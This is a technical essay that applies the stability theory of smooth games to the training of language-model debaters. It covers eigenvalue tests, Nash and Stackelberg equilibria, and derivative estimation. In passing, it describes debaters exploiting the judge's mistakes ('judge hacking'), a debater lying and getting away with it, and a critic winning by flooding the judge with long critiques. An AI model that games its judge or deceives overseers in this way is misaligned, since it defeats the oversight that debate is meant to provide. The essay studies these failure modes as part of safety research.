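# Can the stability theory of smooth games guide the training of language-model debaters?

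## What debate training is and why its stability is in question

Debate training is a form of reinforcement learning in which two language models argue against each other before a judge, and each earns a reward for convincing the judge. Reinforcement learning adjusts a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so that outputs that earned a high reward become more likely. The reward usually comes from a source that can check the work, such as a human rater or an answer key. On long or difficult tasks, there may be no answer key, and the rater may be unable to tell a sound answer from a merely plausible one. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) suggested having a second model look for the flaws. A person who could not find a mistake alone may well recognise it once an opponent has pointed it out.

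Irving and colleagues' case for debate rests on an empirical claim, that in a debate it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. If that holds, a model trained to win should become honest, because honesty is the best way to win. This conclusion also assumes that training updates lead the models towards the best play and keep them there. Irving and colleagues stated this as a hope, and later in the same paper they listed it among their reasons to worry.

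### How a debate run works

In the original version of debate, both debaters see a question, each gives an answer, they take turns making short statements, and a human picks the winner. In a newer version, a proposer gives an answer and a critic argues against it. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, ran this version at Google DeepMind on competition-style mathematics problems. (RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, where a model supplies the reward.) A model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class played both debaters, and the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite was the judge.

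1. The proposer receives a question, reasons in a private scratchpad that neither the critic nor the judge sees, and writes a solution with a final answer.
2. The critic reads the question and the solution and writes a critique, within a limit of 50, 100 or 150 words depending on the run.
3. In a longer variant, the proposer writes a rebuttal.
4. The judge reads the exchange and decides whether the final answer is correct. It does this eight times independently, and the proposer's reward r is the share of verdicts in its favour. The critic gets 1 − r, so six favourable verdicts out of eight give the proposer 0.75 and the critic 0.25.

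Apart from penalties for breaking the format or the word limit, the two debaters' rewards add up to one, so whatever one gains the other loses. Such a game has the same equilibria as a zero-sum game, where the rewards add up to zero.

The verdicts then have to change the weights. Researchers call a model a policy when they treat it as a rule that gives every possible response y to a prompt x a probability π(y | x). Write θ for the weights and r(y) for the reward that a response goes on to earn. The policy gradient is then

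$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}[r(y)] = \mathbb{E}\big[\, r(y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\big].$$

The left side is the direction in which a small change of the weights raises the expected reward fastest. The right side is an average, so we can estimate it by sampling responses and their rewards, without differentiating the judge. Training then adjusts the weights to make each sampled response more likely in proportion to its reward. In practice, one usually subtracts the average reward first, so that better-than-average responses become more likely and the others less likely.

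Kenton and colleagues use a proprietary algorithm, but they describe how it generates samples. For each question, the program picks one turn of the debate at random, plays the earlier turns once, draws several alternative responses at the chosen turn, and continues the debate from each to a verdict. Only these alternatives contribute to the gradient, so in a two-turn debate roughly half of each batch trains the proposer and half trains the critic.

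A single model plays both roles under different prompts, so both halves update the same weights. This is self-play, training a model against itself, which had worked well for Go and chess. Irving and colleagues pointed out that shared weights keep the debaters evenly matched, which matters because a much stronger debater could tell lies that its opponent cannot refute. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a blog post with the same title as the paper, Brown-Cohen and Kenton explain that they keep only the proposer's first answer at deployment and mostly do not care what the critic says, as long as it makes that answer better.

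The judge in these runs is frozen, meaning that its weights stay fixed while the debaters train. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) also used a frozen judge in an earlier experiment, reported in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*. They fine-tuned GPT-4-Turbo on human verdicts about debates, then used its confidence as the reward for debaters built on a small Llama 3 model. A learned judge keeps training during the run, for instance on new human verdicts about the debaters' latest arguments. Irving and colleagues expected to need models that predict human verdicts, because human time is expensive. In their own small experiment, with debates about images of handwritten digits, they fixed the judge in advance because training it jointly with the debaters would have assumed knowledge of the truth during the game, which debate is meant to work without.

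Any judge makes mistakes, and a debater can win by exploiting them, which is called judge hacking. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reviews recent training results and calls debate promising, but lists exploitation of the judge as an open challenge.

### Where a run might settle

A debater's strategy is how it responds to any question and any opponent, as determined by its weights. Two strategies form a Nash equilibrium when neither debater could raise its expected reward by changing only its own strategy. Gradient training makes small changes, so the more fitting notion is a local Nash equilibrium, where neither debater could gain by making a *small* change to its own strategy. This is a much weaker condition, since a critic might be unable to improve through any slight adjustment even though a very different style of critique would win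 far more often.

In a Stackelberg equilibrium, one player, the leader, commits to a strategy first, anticipating that the follower will see it and pick a best reply. Rock-paper-scissors without randomisation has no Nash equilibrium, because at least one player would always do better by switching moves. It does have a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which the leader picks any move and loses to the follower's reply.

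The critic writes after seeing the proposer's answer, but that alone does not make it a Stackelberg follower. A follower responds to the leader's whole strategy, which in training would mean letting the critic adapt fully each time the proposer's weights change. Kenton and colleagues instead train both roles at once. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) does use a leading proposer, in theorems about a related protocol.

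### The cycle that Irving and colleagues described

Under the heading "Are equilibria stable during training?", Irving and colleagues suppose that honest play is an equilibrium and ask whether gradient descent would find it. They sketch how it could fail:

1. Both debaters become honest, and in getting there they pick up the skill of exposing an opponent's mistakes.
2. With nobody lying any more, that skill fades, or at any rate the part of it that catches lies.
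3. One debater starts to lie again and, for a time, gets away with it.

Presumably the lies then revive the skill of exposing them, and the round starts again.

The policy gradient explains the second step fairly well, because it reinforces only behavior that appears in the sampled debates. When no debate contains a lie, skill at refuting lies earns no reward. The reward then does nothing to maintain that skill, and updates made for other reasons can erode it.

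How serious this is depends on the protocol. In the experiment by Arnesen and colleagues, one debater always had to defend the correct answer to a multiple-choice question and the other a wrong one, so there was always a false answer to argue against. Irving and colleagues left such assignments out of their main proposal because they did not want to reward any debater for fooling the judge. With a proposer and a critic, the effect is harder to predict. The critic earns its reward by opposing the answer, whether or not it is correct, so it always gets practice. But if nearly all the answers were correct, it would mostly be practising attacks on correct answers and could get worse at finding real errors. The runs by Kenton and colleagues did not get near that point, since even at their best the proposer got about a quarter of the held-out problems wrong.

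One remedy is to keep a pool of opponents from earlier stages of training, so that a debater still faces dishonest opponents after its current one has become honest. Irving and colleagues note that a pool offers no guarantee and is not always necessary. The first version of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, trained against a pool, but later versions did not. Irving and colleagues knew of no theory explaining why self-play should converge stably to optimal play, though they expected debate to benefit from any progress on competitive training.

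### Three meanings of "stability"

The cycle raises the question of whether training would return the weights to a rest point after something shifts them slightly, such as a batch of odd questions or a lie that happens to succeed. The rest point is locally stable if training returns the weights to it after any small enough shift. Irving and colleagues distinguish debaters that are safe because they stay honest throughout training from debaters that are safe because debate corrects even a sudden large defection. A run could have the first kind of safety without the second, and local stability does not guarantee recovery from a large defection.

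Engineers also call a run stable when it proceeds smoothly, without performance collapsing or one debater dominating. Kenton and colleagues use the word this way when they report cutting the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, to a quarter for the sake of stability. They also credit word limits with stabilising training, because without them the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and soon won almost every debate. This property is different from local stability, and a run can have one without the other. A critic that wins everything by overwhelming the judge with long critiques may well sit at a locally stable point, to which training would return after small disturbances. A steady win rate also doesn't show that training has settled, because, as Kenton and colleagues remark, both debaters can keep changing while the win rate stays the same.

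Brown-Cohen and colleagues use "stability" for a property of arguments. In their protocol, prover-estimator debate, the proposer breaks a claim into subclaims and the critic estimates the probabilities of their answers. An argument is ρ-stable if its conclusion does not depend on small changes in those probabilities. More exactly, if errors make each subclaim's answer wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion must be wrong with probability at most ρε, however the errors are correlated.

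Their example is the claim that most studies of a drug find it effective, when two thirds of them do. Overturning a sixth of all the studies, which is a quarter of the favourable ones, destroys the majority. If one picks that quarter at random, each favourable study is wrong with probability 1/4 and the conclusion is wrong every time, so ρ = 4. A proof with a hundred steps that must all hold does much worse, at ρ = 100, since it can fail every time even though each step fails only once in a hundred. (An earlier preprint defined the condition through conditional probabilities, which led to an error in the main theorem. The corrected definition uses the probability of each subclaim taken singly.)

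An argument can be ρ-stable even if the training run that produced it cycles. The protocol also needs stable training, because Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove results about equilibria and rely on "standard methods that converge to Stackelberg equilibria in zero-sum games" to reach one.

### What the theory of smooth games offers

For the weights, we can turn to the theory of smooth games. In a smooth game, each player chooses from a continuous range, and the payoffs vary smoothly with the choices. *On Gradient-Based Learning in Continuous Games* (Mazumdar, Ratliff and Sastry, 2018) treats a group of players, each following the gradient of its own payoff, as one moving system. When the steps are very small, the players' combined parameters follow a differential equation. Classical results on such equations describe the motion near a rest point, where every player's gradient is zero. The framework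 covers noisy gradient estimates, and Mazumdar and colleagues name policy-gradient learning by several agents as one of its applications, so debate training appears to fit.

If anything, the theory supports Irving and colleagues' worry, and it does not provide the guarantee they lacked. Two learners with opposed aims can cycle because each one's step changes the function the other is optimizing, whereas a single learner descending a fixed smooth loss in small enough steps cannot, because the loss keeps falling. Mazumdar and colleagues also show that gradient learners may settle at points that are not Nash equilibria, even in zero-sum games. In general-sum games, where one player's gain need not be the other's loss, gradient learners almost surely avoid some Nash equilibria. *Stability of Gradient Learning Dynamics in Continuous Games* (2020) starts from these mismatches and works out when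 equilibria and stable points coincide in two-player games.

In the stability theory of smooth games, the eigenvalues of a certain matrix show whether training would return to a given rest point after a small disturbance. This test would be useful for a debate run, if anyone could carry it out.

There are three reasons to doubt that the stability test can guide the training of language-model debaters. First, the test requires payoffs that vary smoothly, but debaters produce words, which are discrete. No critique lies halfway between two others, even if the probabilities of both change smoothly with the weights. Second, the test requires a fixed game, but a learned judge changes the payoffs while the debaters are still adapting to them. Third, the test's matrix has a row and a column for every weight. For a model with a billion weights, which is small by current standards, the matrix would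 have 10¹⁸ entries and take up about four million terabytes at four bytes per entry.

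## The eigenvalue test for local stability

Suppose that the proposer and the critic are two separate models, that the judge is frozen, and that the payoff varies smoothly with the weights. Write x for the proposer's weights, y for the critic's, and V(x, y) for the payoff, which is the proposer's expected reward. The critic receives −V. (The 1 − r that Kenton and colleagues gave their critic has the same gradient.) The proposer climbs V while the critic descends it, and together their weights move in the direction of the game gradient

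$$F(x,y) = \begin{pmatrix} \nabla_x V \\ -\nabla_y V \end{pmatrix}.$$

At a rest point F is zero. The game Jacobian collects the derivatives of F:

$$J = \begin{pmatrix} V_{xx} & V_{xy} \\ -V_{yx} & -V_{yy} \end{pmatrix}.$$

V_xx holds the second derivatives of V in the proposer's weights, and V_yy holds those in the critic's. The mixed derivatives V_xy measure how a change in the critic's weights alters the proposer's gradient. For a single learner climbing a fixed function, the corresponding matrix is symmetric, so all its eigenvalues are real. The minus signs in the lower row make J asymmetric, so it can have complex eigenvalues, which produce cycling.

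### From eigenvalues to motion

At a small displacement z from a rest point, F is approximately Jz, because F is zero at the rest point. J multiplies each of its eigenvectors v by a number, the eigenvalue λ, so Jv = λv. If learning is continuous, a displacement along v changes by the factor e^{λt} in time t. For λ = a + bi, this factor has size e^{at}, so the displacement grows if a is positive and shrinks if a is negative, while b sets the speed of rotation. Complex eigenvalues come in pairs a ± bi, and each pair corresponds to a spiral in some plane.

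In continuous learning, a rest point is locally stable if every eigenvalue of J has a negative real part. Fiez and Ratliff (2020), in *Gradient Descent-Ascent Provably Converges to Strict Local Minmax Equilibria*, quote a sharper form of the classical theorem, in which this condition holds exactly when small disturbances die away exponentially fast. A single eigenvalue with a positive real part makes the point unstable, because some disturbances then grow no matter how small they start. The eigenvalues describe the motion only in a neighbourhood of the rest point, which could be tiny, and they do not determine its size.

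Actual training takes steps of finite size h. If both players update at once, the new weights are the old ones plus hF, which near the rest point multiplies the displacement by I + hJ (I is the identity matrix). The eigenvalues of that matrix are 1 + hλ, so the displacement shrinks if every |1 + hλ| is below 1. Squaring gives

$$|1+h\lambda|^2 = 1 + 2h\,\mathrm{Re}\,\lambda + h^2|\lambda|^2,$$

which is below 1 when

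$$h < \frac{-2\,\mathrm{Re}\,\lambda}{|\lambda|^2}.$$

Mescheder, Nowozin and Geiger (2017) derive the same bound in a slightly different form in *The Numerics of GANs*. The bound has to hold for every eigenvalue, so the eigenvalue with the smallest bound limits the step size for the whole run. If any eigenvalue has a positive or zero real part, no positive step size h satisfies the bound. For a fixed negative real part, a larger imaginary part reduces the permitted step. Once rotation dominates, that step is roughly proportional to the inverse square of the ratio of the imaginary part to the real part. Each step follows a tangent to the spiral and lands slightly outside it, and the inward pull has to make up for that error.

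Besides indicating whether a run recovers from disturbances, the criterion restricts where it can end up. Mazumdar and colleagues consider strict saddle points, where some eigenvalues have positive real parts and the others have negative ones. They show that gradient learners converge to such a point only from a set of starting weights of measure zero, so a random start almost surely avoids it. The proof assumes twice continuously differentiable payoffs, a bound L on the size of the game Jacobian everywhere, and learning rates below 1/L. They also prove a version for noisy gradients if the noise averages to zero and has finite variance. These results don't guarantee that a run converges, since it could cycle forever.

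### Why a zero real part leaves the test undecided

The simplest game with cycles has one parameter per player and the payoff V = xy. Its game gradient is (y, −x), its only rest point is the origin, and

$$J = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ -1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \lambda = \pm i.$$

Under continuous learning, the players circle the origin at a constant distance. The origin is therefore not locally stable in the sense used here, which requires the players to return to it.

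Adding terms that leave J unchanged at a rest point can make that point either stable or unstable. For example, the quartic terms in V = xy − x⁴/4 + y⁴/4 have zero second derivatives at the origin, so the eigenvalues are still ±i. But the squared distance from the origin now changes at the rate −2(x⁴ + y⁴), so the players spiral inwards, with the distance falling roughly as 1/√t. Reversing the signs of the quartic terms makes the players spiral outwards. These two games and the original, V = xy, have the same Jacobian at the origin but behave differently, so no test based on J alone could distinguish them. The eigenvalue test is inconclusive at any rest point where no eigenvalue has a positive real part and at least one has a real part of zero.

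Eigenvalues of ±i leave stability undecided in continuous time, but with finite simultaneous steps they make the equilibrium unstable. In the game V = xy, each step multiplies the distance from the origin by √(1 + h²). At h = 0.1 this factor is about 1.005, so the distance doubles in about 139 steps, a little over two full turns. Smaller steps slow this drift but don't stop it. With the stabilising fourth-power terms, the players still drift outwards when they are very near the origin. At h = 0.1 they then settle into a loop of radius roughly 0.26, so the run would appear neither to converge nor to diverge.

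Mescheder, Geiger and Nowozin (2018), in *Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?*, found this behaviour in a toy generative adversarial network (GAN). In a GAN, a generator produces images and a discriminator tries to tell them from real ones. Their toy generator outputs a single number θ, the real data are all at 0, and the discriminator scores a number by multiplying it by a slope ψ. Near the equilibrium, this is the game V = xy up to a scale factor. Under continuous training, θ² + ψ² stays constant. Under simultaneous steps, the distance from the equilibrium grows at every step, whatever the learning rate. When the two players took turns to update, they cycled stably around the equilibrium. Optimistic and extragradient methods change the update rule to counter such rotation. With a different, widely used loss, the continuous version converged, but extremely slowly.

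Mescheder and colleagues attribute the problem to a missing incentive, since nothing pushes the discriminator towards its own equilibrium value once the generator is right. The cycle that Irving and colleagues feared has the same feature. While nobody lies, the payoff does not change with the critic's skill at catching lies, so V_yy contributes no damping in that direction. The test may therefore be inconclusive at an honest equilibrium of debate.

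### How damping sets the step size

Now charge each player for moving away from zero, by subtracting 0.05x² from V = xy and adding 0.05y². (The second term is a charge too, since y wants V to be low.) The Jacobian becomes

$$J = \begin{pmatrix} -0.1 & 1 \\ -1 & -0.1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \lambda = -0.1 \pm i.$$

Both real parts are negative, so the origin is stable under continuous learning. With finite steps of size h, it is stable when h is below 0.2/1.01, or about 0.198. At h = 0.1 the distance from the origin now halves in about 139 steps, while at h = 0.25 it grows again. The growth occurs because the step is too long, but an engineer who saw that run might conclude that the game had no stable equilibrium there.

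Weak damping also slows training. If the real part were −0.01 instead of −0.1, the largest permitted step would fall to about 0.02. Even with the best step, halving the distance would take about 13,900 updates, a hundred times as many as before.

Real networks can come close to this regime. In the 2017 paper, Mescheder and colleagues trained a small GAN, with four hidden layers of 16 units in each network, to reproduce eight clusters of points arranged in a circle. Near the equilibrium, most of the eigenvalues lay very close to the imaginary axis. Ordinary simultaneous training jumped between clusters and had not converged after 20,000 steps. The test is still used for GANs. *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN!*, a 2025 paper on a modern baseline GAN, sets out the test in both continuous and finite-step form in an appendix on convergence.

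### Strict Nash equilibria of a zero-sum game are stable

The examples so far have needed explicit eigenvalues, but for one important class of rest points, the structure of the game determines local stability without them. Jin, Netrapalli and Jordan (2019), in *What is Local Optimality in Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Optimization?*, call a rest point a strict local Nash equilibrium when each player's own payoff curves downwards in every direction the player controls. In our notation, this means that V_xx is negative definite and V_yy is positive definite. (A symmetric matrix S is negative definite if vᵀSv is negative for every nonzero vector v, and positive definite if vᵀSv is positive for every such v.) Mazumdar and colleagues call the same thing a differential Nash equilibrium.

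Every such point of a zero-sum game is locally stable under continuous learning. To prove it, split J into a symmetric part, (J + Jᵀ)/2, and a remainder. The mixed derivatives appear in J once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they cancel in the symmetric part:

$$\tfrac12\,(J+J^{\top}) = \begin{pmatrix} V_{xx} & 0 \\ 0 & -V_{yy} \end{pmatrix}.$$

Both blocks are negative definite, hence so is the whole matrix. Now let v be an eigenvector of J with length 1 and eigenvalue λ. Writing v* for its conjugate transpose,

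$$\mathrm{Re}\,\lambda = v^{*}\,\tfrac12\,(J+J^{\top})\,v < 0.$$

This holds for every eigenvalue, so the equilibrium meets the criterion. The same calculation shows that the distance from the equilibrium is always decreasing, at least in the linear approximation. The interaction between the players rotates the displacement without lengthening it.

The result holds for every positive ratio of learning rates. Letting y learn τ times as fast as x multiplies the lower row of J by τ. If u and w are the displacements of x and y, the quantity |u|² + |w|²/τ changes at the rate 2(uᵀV_xx u − wᵀV_yy w), which does not contain τ and is always negative. *Stability of Gradient Learning Dynamics in Continuous Games* proves the result by a different method.

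The proof depends on the players being opposed, because their opposition makes the mixed terms cancel. The terms still cancel if we add a penalty that depends only on one player's own weights, but not if the players share interests. For example, if both players maximise −x²/2 − y²/2 + 2xy, the origin is a strict local Nash equilibrium, because neither gains by moving alone. But the eigenvalues of J are 1 and −3, and the players move away from the origin together along the line x = y. Mazumdar and colleagues use games of this form to show that gradient learning can avoid a Nash equilibrium.

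The second-derivative conditions also need to be strict. The origin of V = xy is a Nash equilibrium, because neither player can gain by moving alone, yet simultaneous steps always lead away from it. Mazumdar and colleagues show that in almost all games with smooth payoffs, every local Nash equilibrium satisfies the strict conditions. But "almost all" refers to the set of all smooth payoffs, and the payoffs people train on may belong to a special family where this fails. The toy GAN is an exception, and Mescheder and colleagues regard it as typical of GANs whose data fill only a thin slice of the space of possible images.

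### A stable point need not be a Nash equilibrium

The converse of the theorem is false. Consider

$$V = \tfrac12 x^2 + 2xy + \tfrac32 y^2, \qquad J = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 2 \\ -2 & -3 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The eigenvalues add up to −2 and their product is 1, so both are −1 and the origin is stable. But with y fixed at zero, the payoff is x²/2, which is smallest at x = 0, so the maximising player would gain from a small move in either direction.

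It comes back because the other player reacts. If x alone is displaced, it first moves further out, to about 1.2 times its starting displacement. Meanwhile y shifts the opposite way, which reverses x's gradient, and both then return to the origin. This temporary growth cannot occur near a strict Nash equilibrium, where the distance to the equilibrium falls throughout. In a debate, a proposer at a point like the origin could win more often by changing its arguments slightly in either direction, but the critic would soon adapt and take back more than the proposer had gained.

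The strength of the players' interaction determines whether the origin is stable. If we replace the coefficient 2 of xy with b, the eigenvalues become −1 ± √(4 − b²). With no interaction, they are 1 and −3, each player's own curvature, and the origin is unstable. As b grows, the eigenvalues approach each other, and the origin becomes stable once b² exceeds 3. Beyond b = 2, the eigenvalues are complex, with a real part of −1, the average of the two curvatures. The rotation makes the well-placed player's strong curvature compensate for the other player's bad position.

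*Stability of Gradient Learning Dynamics in Continuous Games* gives bounds of the same kind for zero-sum games in which the players have many weights. The bounds use each player's own curvatures, which are the eigenvalues of V_xx for one player and of −V_yy for the other. Every real eigenvalue of J lies between the lowest and highest curvatures found across both players. For a complex eigenvalue, the real part lies between the average of the two players' lowest curvatures and the average of their highest. The size of the imaginary part is at most the norm of V_xy, which is the greatest factor by which that matrix stretches a vector.

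These bounds give a safe step size at a strict Nash equilibrium without computing the eigenvalues of J. If all own curvatures lie between −L and −μ, with μ positive, and V_xy has norm B, then any h below 2μ/(L² + B²) is safe. For the damped game above, with μ = L = 0.1 and B = 1, the formula gives 0.198 again. In general the formula is conservative, because it combines the weakest damping with the strongest rotation even when they occur in different directions.

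### Stackelberg equilibria and the learning-rate ratio

Although the origin of V = x²/2 + 2xy + 3y²/2 is not a Nash equilibrium, it is a Stackelberg equilibrium with x as the leader. For a given x, the follower y minimises V by choosing y = −2x/3. Substituting that reply leaves the leader with

$$V\!\left(x, -\tfrac{2x}{3}\right) = -\tfrac16 x^2,$$

which is highest at x = 0. A leader that anticipates the reply has no reason to move.

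Jin and colleagues give this idea a local form for players with many parameters, the local minimax point. The follower must be at a local optimum, and no small move by the leader may pay once the follower has made its best nearby reply. The follower's reply may be larger than the leader's move, as long as its permitted range shrinks to zero along with the leader's. With signs adapted to a maximising leader, a rest point qualifies strictly if V_yy is positive definite and the matrix

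$$S = V_{xx} - V_{xy}V_{yy}^{-1}V_{yx}$$

is negative definite. S is the curvature of the leader's payoff after the follower's reply. In the example it is 1 − 4/3 = −1/3. A strict local Nash equilibrium always meets both conditions, because V_xx is already negative definite there and the subtraction can only lower it.

Stability of a Stackelberg equilibrium depends on who learns faster. Let y again learn at τ times the speed of x. For the example,

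$$J_\tau = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 2 \\ -2\tau & -3\tau \end{pmatrix}.$$

For a two-by-two matrix, both eigenvalues have negative real parts exactly when the determinant is positive and the trace, the sum of the diagonal entries, is negative. The determinant is τ, which is always positive. The trace is 1 − 3τ, so the origin is stable if τ is above 1/3. If τ is below 1/3, y learns at less than one third of x's speed, and the origin is unstable because the follower reacts too slowly to cancel the leader's short-term gains.

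Swapping the two curvatures gives V = 3x²/2 + 2xy + y²/2. The origin is still a Stackelberg equilibrium with x leading, since S = −1. At equal learning rates, however, both eigenvalues are +1, so the origin is unstable. It is stable only if y learns more than three times as fast as x. Jin and colleagues illustrate their definition with a game that, in the sign convention used here, is V = x² − 5xy + y². For this game the threshold ratio of y's learning rate to x's is 1, so the eigenvalue test does not decide stability at equal rates.

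Jin and colleagues prove that some Stackelberg equilibria are unstable at any fixed ratio, and that some stable points are not Stackelberg equilibria whichever player leads. The two sets match only in the limit as τ grows without bound. The stable points of a twice-differentiable game then become the strict local minimax points, possibly along with some rest points at which V_yy is singular, meaning that it has a zero eigenvalue.

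Fiez and Ratliff prove that a rest point is stable at every ratio above some finite τ* if and only if it is a strict Stackelberg equilibrium with the slower player as leader. Their theorem assumes that the payoff is twice continuously differentiable and that neither S nor V_yy is singular at the rest point. The result holds because, as the ratio grows, one group of eigenvalues approaches those of S and the rest approach those of −τV_yy. The first group describes the leader's slow motion against a follower that always replies well, and the second describes the follower's rapid motion towards its reply. Fiez and Ratliff also extend the convergence result to noisy gradients.

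They also prove that any stable point that is not such an equilibrium becomes unstable once the learning-rate ratio τ is large enough. In one of their examples, each player has two parameters, and the point puts one of them at its worst value for that player. The point is stable at equal learning rates, but working out its eigenvalues shows that it stays stable only while τ is between 1/2 and 2. Its stability therefore depends on the players learning at similar speeds rather than on any agreement between their interests.

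In principle, varying the ratio can therefore distinguish the two kinds of stable point. A strict local Nash equilibrium is stable at every ratio. If instead one player's payoff curves upwards in some direction, so that it could gain by moving alone, slowing the other player enough makes the point unstable, because the first can move away from it before the other responds. *Stability of Gradient Learning Dynamics in Continuous Games* proves this for players with one parameter each, and the same argument works for players with many.

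Raising the ratio means the leader must take smaller steps. In the first example, τ = 30 gives eigenvalues of about −0.34 and −88.7, so the leader's step must stay below about 0.023, compared with 2 at equal rates. In a game dominated by rotation, however, a higher ratio can speed up training. In a four-parameter example in *Stability of Gradient Learning Dynamics in Continuous Games*, training converged fastest at a ratio of about 28.

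One usually cannot determine τ* in advance, either. Fiez and Ratliff compute it from the eigenvalues of a matrix whose number of rows is the product of the two players' parameter counts. For two debaters with a billion weights each, that matrix has 10¹⁸ rows, while J has two billion. If V_yy is singular, τ* may not exist. In the game V = xy, for example, the eigenvalues are ±i√τ, so changing τ changes only the speed of rotation. Mescheder and colleagues likewise found that giving the toy GAN's players different learning rates did not help it converge.

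A more basic obstacle arises when the follower has two very different replies that are equally good. Jin and colleagues give an example which, with signs reversed, is V = cos y − 0.2xy, for x and y in a bounded range. At x = 0 the follower does best at either y = π or y = −π. If x moves in either direction, one of these replies becomes more damaging, so x = 0 is the leader's best choice against a follower that searches its whole range. But against y = π alone the leader's gradient is −0.2π, so this global Stackelberg equilibrium is not a rest point and the eigenvalue test does not apply to it. A proposer whose safest answer leaves it equally exposed to two different lines of attack would be in the same position. Brown-Cohen and colleagues assume in their guarantees that training reaches a Stackelberg equilibrium. If the equilibrium has this form, gradient steps would move the proposer away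 from it even without a disturbance.

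## Writing a debate training run as a differentiable game

The payoff V varies smoothly with the weights even though words are discrete, because V is an average over all the debates the models might produce, and the weights affect this average only through the probability of each debate.

Write q for a question, a for everything the proposer then writes (including its private scratchpad), and c for everything the critic writes. Let R(q, a, c) be the expected share of the frozen judge's verdicts that favour the proposer after that exchange. If q comes up with probability D(q), a two-turn debate has the payoff

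$$V(x,y)=\sum_{q}D(q)\sum_{a}\sum_{c}\pi_x(a\mid q)\,\pi_y(c\mid q,a)\,R(q,a,c).$$

A length limit makes this sum finite, though very long. Models write in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. With 100,000 possible tokens and a limit of 1,000 per critique, there are about 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible critiques. Changing one digit of an answer may switch the judge from acceptance to rejection, but this does not cause a jump in V as the weights change, because R assigns each transcript a fixed number that does not depend on the weights.

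Suppose the critic has two possible critiques, and the proposer wins 90% of the time against the first and 30% against the second. The critic picks the first with probability 1/(1 + e^{−w}), where w is a single weight. Each mixture of the two critiques has its own payoff, so moving w from 0 to 0.1, which raises the probability of the first critique from 50% to about 52.5%, raises V from 0.6 to about 0.615.

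The probabilities also have to be smooth in the weights. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that in a transformer, the standard architecture for language models, the internal state after the last token is a real-analytic function of the weights. This means that a convergent power series represents it near every setting of the weights, so all its derivatives exist. The token probabilities are then computed by a linear map and a softmax, which turns scores into positive probabilities that add up to one. Both steps are analytic too. The theorem fixes the context length, requires a small positive constant in the denominator of each normalisation layer, and assumes an analytic activation function. *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (2026) notes, in a similar proof about a model's inputs, that common activation functions such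 as exact GELU and SiLU qualify. V is therefore a finite sum of products of analytic functions, so J exists at every setting of the weights.

### Estimating the derivatives from sampled debates

Nobody can add up 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ terms, but sampling can estimate the derivatives of the sum. The gradient of a probability equals the probability times the gradient of its logarithm. Define the score functions

$$s_x=\nabla_x\log\pi_x(a\mid q),\qquad s_y=\nabla_y\log\pi_y(c\mid q,a).$$

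Differentiating V once gives the policy gradient, V_x = E[R s_x], where the average runs over sampled debates. Differentiating again gives

$$V_{xx}=\mathbb{E}\big[R\,(s_x s_x^{\top}+\nabla_x^2\log\pi_x)\big],\qquad V_{xy}=\mathbb{E}\big[R\,s_x s_y^{\top}\big],$$

and V_yy has the same form as V_xx. The mixed formula is shorter because no single token's probability depends on both players' weights. Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, derived it for agents that choose their actions independently at each step and pointed out that it is exact in expectation. It also holds for a critic that reads the answer first, since the answer enters π_y as text and brings no proposer weights with it.

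Discrete outputs therefore make the derivative estimates noisy. The noise is worse for second derivatives than for first derivatives, because a score function is a sum over tokens and the second-derivative formulas multiply two such sums. Roughly, the noise in a gradient estimate grows with the square root of the response length, while the noise in V_xx grows in proportion to the length.

Differentiating twice in standard training software does not compute these second derivatives correctly. Most programs obtain the policy gradient from a surrogate loss, R log π with the sampled reward R held constant, for which *Gradient Estimation Using Stochastic Computation Graphs* (2015) gives a general recipe. The first derivative of this loss is correct on average, but Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues warn in *DiCE* (2018) that differentiating the resulting estimate again leaves out terms. For V_xx,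 the missing term is the product s_x s_xᵀ. The error is worse for a debate because the sampled proposer gradient R s_x contains no critic weights, so its derivative in y is zero. The computed J then has no mixed blocks and only real eigenvalues, which would lead an engineer who relied on it to conclude that the two debaters could never cycle, whatever the game.

*DiCE* fixes this by multiplying each reward by exp(τ − τ̄), where τ is the log-probability of the sampled text and τ̄ is the same number treated as a constant during differentiation. The factor always equals one, but its derivatives supply the missing terms.

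KL penalties need similar care. *A Variance-Reduced Cubic-Regularized Newton for Policy Optimization* (2025) derives the gradient and second derivatives of the expected return by assuming that rewards do not depend on the weights. According to *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025), however, language-model training with PPO customarily includes a KL penalty in the reward, and this penalty contains log π, which depends on the weights. V stays smooth, but its second derivatives gain further terms. *DiCE* includes a one-parameter example of a reward that depends directly on the weight, where the true second derivative is −4 but repeated use of surrogate losses gives −2.

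### What does break smoothness

Many large models are mixtures of experts. For each token, a router scores subnetworks called experts, and only the k with the highest scores process it. The output jumps when a small change in the weights swaps the experts ranked k and k+1. This happens at different weights for different texts, so V has a huge number of jumps, most of them tiny because each affects only texts of low probability. The sampling formulas account for none of these jumps because they hold the current choice of experts fixed when differentiating.

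Truncated sampling has a similar effect. If a program samples only from the most probable tokens, say those that make up 95% of the total probability, a slight change in the weights can admit a token that previously had probability zero. Also, if the program computes log π from the full distribution while sampling from the truncated one, its average update is no longer the gradient of V. In the extreme case, where the model always writes its most probable token, V is constant except at jumps, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere and can't guide training. Sampling at any positive temperature without truncation avoids these jumps.

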